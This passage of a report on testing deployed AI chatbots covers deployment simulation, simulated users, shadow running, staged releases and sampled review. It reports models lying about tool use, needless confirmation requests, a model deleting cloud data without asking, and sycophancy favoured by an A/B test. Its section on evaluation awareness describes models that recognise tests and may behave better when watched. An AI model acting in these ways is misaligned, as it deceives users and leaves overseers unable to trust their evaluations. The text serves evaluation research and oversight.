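The retailer could learn from real conversations what its invented messages leave out, but those conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes medical or financial details. Pan and colleagues found that 69% of the deployed systems they surveyed retrieved confidential data.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, shows how strict the precautions can be. Automatic filters removed phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details before the researchers received the data. The researchers analysed only measurements such as sentence length and classifier outputs, and published only totals covering more than 200 users.

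That is enough to study broad trends, but a tester usually needs the exact words that caused a failure. A filter could also remove the cause. If a customer pastes in an order confirmation and the bot mistakes part of the postcode for the order number, the bot may handle the same message correctly once the postcode is filtered out.

Engineers can have the same trouble with their own product, as Anthropic's engineers did with the Claude server bugs. A company can ask users to report bad conversations, but users can report only the faults they notice. Customers who believe a wrong refund deadline have no reason to complain until they learn it is wrong.

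### Updates by the model's supplier

A company that rents its model from a supplier also has to retest when the supplier changes the model, but it doesn't always know when that happens. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that suppliers can update a hosted model without changing its version name. A test suite that runs only when the company changes its own code would miss such an update.

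Suppliers announce when they will retire a model, but many developers act late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied code changes on GitHub that moved applications away from retired models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. The share of applications that broke may be lower, since only 40% of the late changes were clearly repairs and some applications may not have been in use. Kim's search terms also included an error message that appears when a model no longer exists, so the sample probably overrepresents late repairs.

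Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic retired three older Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice, and 86% to 98% of the changes came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and about 14% came late, though replacing the API took more work, which may have prompted earlier planning. One person would need more than 60 days to judge the retailer's 12,500 conversations.

Few developers seem to test the replacement model systematically. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, although 11% of the changes added at least one line of checking code. Some applications hid the failure from their users, including a dog-breed identifier that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

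Even a better model can break things that used to work. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared successive OpenAI models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions. They asked each model every question 50 times to separate real changes from chance. Average scores rose by up to 7.3 percentage points in some comparisons, yet in those comparisons the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. Finding these losses took 45,000 answers per model, which few product teams would pay for at every update. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept its old model running beside the new one because upgrades could break its agent.

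### The case for a narrow suite

A small test suite makes sense if the team uses it to check for known faults. A person needs ten hours to read three hundred conversations, but code can check facts in them, such as refund amounts, much faster. Because the inputs stay the same, engineers can compare two versions case by case and see which requests the newer one handles worse.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed suite of core tasks and past failures that the team reruns whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change. Replies can vary in wording, but the suite flags new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive data. Dai and colleagues also defend conventional tests, because many agent failures start as ordinary bugs, such as a setting that the program doesn't save.

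A fixed test suite can save a lot of time when a supplier replaces a model. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model version the first time. Its engineers then began running a fixed set of tests, rewriting the prompts that failed and repeating until everything passed, which cut the work to a couple of weeks. This is one company's own account, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

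The choice of tests depends on what the team wants to learn. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of how to choose tests for agents, says a subset of tests can be used to estimate performance quickly or to expose failures early. A suite of past failures is suited only to exposing failures, because the pass rate on hard cases doesn't indicate the pass rate in production.

A company can also narrow the product to fit the tests it can run. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. In their survey, 68% of the systems took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. If the retailer let its bot handle only 20 of the 50 intents and sent the rest to staff, the full set of tests would shrink from 12,500 conversations to 5,000.

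## Which methods find these failures earlier?

Even if the retailer limits its bot to 20 intents, its engineers must still guess how customers will word those requests. Metamorphic testing generates variations of the wordings they think of, and drift monitoring can show after release that the messages have changed. The methods below instead use real conversations or imitations of them.

| Method | Source of the conversations | Do customers see the new version's replies? |
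|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Records of past conversations | No |
| Simulated users | A language model playing the customer | No |
| Shadow running | Copies of live requests | No |
| Staged release | Live requests | Yes, a small share of customers |
| Sampled review | The live product's output | Yes, they already have |

### Deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI announced deployment simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by replaying old conversations with it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

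1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that looks for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader check every reply for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast for the released model.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

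The retailer could replay last month's conversations in the same way. Its sample would include messages like "got this as a gift can i send it back", even if no engineer had thought of them.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, after software had removed identifying details. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hate speech and false claims about using a tool. For comparison, they used OpenAI's existing tests, which cover nine of the 20 kinds and consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

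Among failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of failure, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. But the extremism misses still reveal a weakness in the difficult prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show whether a problem is growing.

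The simulation also forecast failure rates. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which shows the simulation could tell common failures from rare ones. Correlation doesn't measure how far off the forecasts were, because forecasts that were all three times too high would still correlate perfectly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more useful figure, a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 7.

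### Where the forecasts failed

Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a test comparing the simulation with the simplest forecast, that each kind of failure would be as common as with the previous model, GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measured how improbable each forecast made the actual number of failures, so large misses on common failures worsened it most. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

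| Failure | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Three kinds of failure largely decided the result. The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but its losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that gain. It did better than the simple forecast, which assumes no change, on eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but on only three of the nine more stable kinds. The simple forecast is hard to beat when rates change little, but it can never give a team advance warning that a failure will become more common.

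Calculator hacking is when a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. It predicted a decrease when the problem was about to triple, so a team relying on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. They replaced them after the release, when they had improved the simulation but had not yet seen the results. The original forecasts of the rates were not significantly better than forecasts based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.13), but the replacements were (p = 0.006). The researchers then found that they had miscalculated the forecasts based on the difficult prompts. Correcting the error narrowed the simulation's lead (p = 0.047). They had seen the results by then, so they don't treat the final figure as confirmatory.

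To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation should have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not do so for the worst errors. The researchers suspect this was because they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a difference they have since corrected. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

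Tools are harder to copy, because files and websites change after the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had a second model invent the tools' responses in a test on coding tasks. At first, a judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

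### What a replay cannot show

Old conversations don't include new kinds of use. If the retailer starts selling subscriptions, none of the customers in those conversations will have asked how to cancel one. OpenAI lists new tools, world events and seasonal changes as similar problems.

The method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

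In a replay, the new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model. If the new model tends to guess too early and build on its guess, the replay will miss most of the damage. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary.

The method also depends on the audit and the graders. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common failure, and the researchers ran the audit in retrospect.

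### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every conventional test, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

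This shows that the model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it was thinking about being tested at the time. The researchers therefore also searched its written reasoning. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from these tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

Newer results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned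 being tested, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Apollo Research tested Astra separately and found statements of such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Models can suspect a test during real use too. According to a reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger this suspicion in both real and simulated conversations. None of this work shows whether a support bot quotes refund deadlines more carefully when it suspects a test.

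### Public conversations for outside testers

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI's researchers tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

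The averages combine kinds of failure with very different errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most connected with agents and tools. WildChat consists largely of short chats, and about two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages. An outside tester could therefore use it to look for harassment, but it would be a poor guide to whether an agent lies about finishing a task.

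Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. All these checks used OpenAI's models and ChatGPT traffic, so the accuracy may not carry over to other companies' products.

### Simulated users

A simulated user can respond to the new version's replies, which a recorded customer can't do. Simulated users are therefore better suited to finding wrong guesses that persist over several turns, unnecessary transfers to staff, and tools called in the wrong order.

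*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that the Brazilian bank Nubank uses to test its card support agents. It invents customers and also answers the agent's tool calls, so that no test reissues a real card. The paper compares four released versions of an agent, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. A simpler simulator, made by just prompting a language model, ranked the best version last.

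The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in eight. The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones.

The simulations found faults before customers encountered them. They exposed failed tool calls and a server setup that couldn't read the model's tool requests. They also showed that one candidate model failed at retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model in use. The team improved the candidate's prompt before trying it on customers. In the live A/B test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person then rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

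That is good evidence that the new version worked, but the test didn't compare it with one developed without simulations. Alcobaça and colleagues also report that each version took 4.4 days with the simulator, compared with 21.2 before. The two figures come from different agents, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference.

Invented tool responses can't reveal a slow payment service or a refund that the bank's system records twice. Simulated customers are too patient, and they are also poor judges. Zhou and colleagues found that they rated agents more favourably than real people did, and Seshadri and colleagues found that they brought out different failures from those real people did. A team can use simulated customers to find faults and discard bad versions, but shouldn't use an agent's success rate with them to predict how often it will succeed with real customers.

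### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version receives copies of live requests while the old version keeps serving customers. The team records the new version's output, but nobody acts on it. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this tests a system with real message lengths and batch sizes, unlike a fixed set of prompts. Shadow running might therefore have exposed the Claude server bug that appeared only at certain batch sizes, if someone had compared the outputs.

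*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured the benefit of shadow running in an experiment on upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots. Tests in an isolated environment detected 60% of the faults found by the two methods, and shadow running added the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case of unstable retrying because those faults depended on live timing. The figures don't include faults that both methods missed.

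Shadow running works especially well for models that only make predictions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022, while officials continued to allocate rental assistance as before. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the 20% that earlier tests had suggested. Because the list was small, the true share for such lists could be from about 14% to 31%. But the test ruled out the common error of letting a model learn from the outcomes it is tested on, since those outcomes hadn't happened yet.

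A bank could run a new fraud detector in the same way and investigate payments on which the two versions disagree. It would still have to wait for chargebacks, and it wouldn't learn whether the payments that the old detector blocked were fraudulent.

Chatbots are harder to test by shadow running because the customer answers the old bot. If the new one asks "Was it a gift?", nobody replies. Shadow running can therefore find slow responses, crashes and bad single replies, but not most of what goes wrong over a whole conversation. The retailer would also have to disconnect the shadow bot from the refund system, or customers could be paid twice.

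### Staged release

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users, who can respond to it and be harmed by its mistakes. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the new version gets about 10% of traffic and the old one returns automatically if the results get worse. A staged release can expose faults that depend on real customers or real tools. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) distinguishes a staged release, meant to compare quality, speed and cost, from an A/B test, meant to measure effects on the business.

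Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, and the company sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one in 10,000 conversations will occur about once a day. It has a 63% chance of occurring on the first day and a 95% chance of occurring within three days.

Some faults are easier to detect than others. If the bot announces a refund that the payment system never recorded, code can check the bot's messages against the payment records in all 10,000 conversations and find the fault the first time it happens. A wrong but plausible deadline creates no such mismatch. In the table below, one in 20 affected customers complains, and staff read 200 randomly chosen conversations with the new version each day.

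| Share of traffic | Faulty conversations | Complaints about the fault | Faulty conversations that staff read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 a day | 1 every 20 days | 1 every 50 days |
| 10% | 10 a day | 1 every 2 days | 1 every 50 days |
| 100% | 100 a day | 5 a day | 1 every 50 days |

If a new version has a rare fault, a company that expands the release from 1% to 100% of customers after a week with no sign of trouble will probably release the fault to everyone. Widening the release brings in more complaints, but the staff are no more likely to find the fault themselves, because they read the same number of conversations at every stage. Common faults are easier to catch early. If the new version fails in 2% of conversations, the staff will read about four failures on the first day, and the company can withdraw it after it has failed 200 customers instead of 20,000.

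The measurements must also cover the fault. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o favoured the flattering version because it measured approval and use.

Conditions can also change during the comparison. Sadeghian and colleagues note that there is little formal research on releasing models in stages while the data is drifting, and that the drift may already have corrupted the new version. Running both versions at the same time helps because a change such as a Christmas rush affects both, but a version that performs better in a quiet week in October may still do worse in December.

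### Sampled review of real conversations

In sampled review, people regularly read a random selection of the live product's output. This can find fluent mistakes that set off no alarm, including kinds nobody has thought to test for. The reviewers need the current policy beside them, or they will accept the old refund deadline just as the customer did.

The rule of three applies here too, and the sample is representative by design. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1%, the retailer's staff would have to read 3,000 conversations without finding a failure, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

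Staff can find more faults in the same time by reading more of the risky conversations, but to estimate the overall failure rate they then need to weight each group by its share of all conversations. Suppose gift returns make up 5% of conversations, and staff read 100 of them and 100 others. They find ten failures among the gift returns and one among the others. The overall failure rate is then about 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 11 out of 200, or 5.5%.

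Automated review can cover far more conversations. OpenAI's audit of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues calculate that the audit should have caught any new kind that occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations, or about 20 in the sample. Their calculation assumes that the audit never misses a problem that appears ten or more times, but they did not test this assumption.
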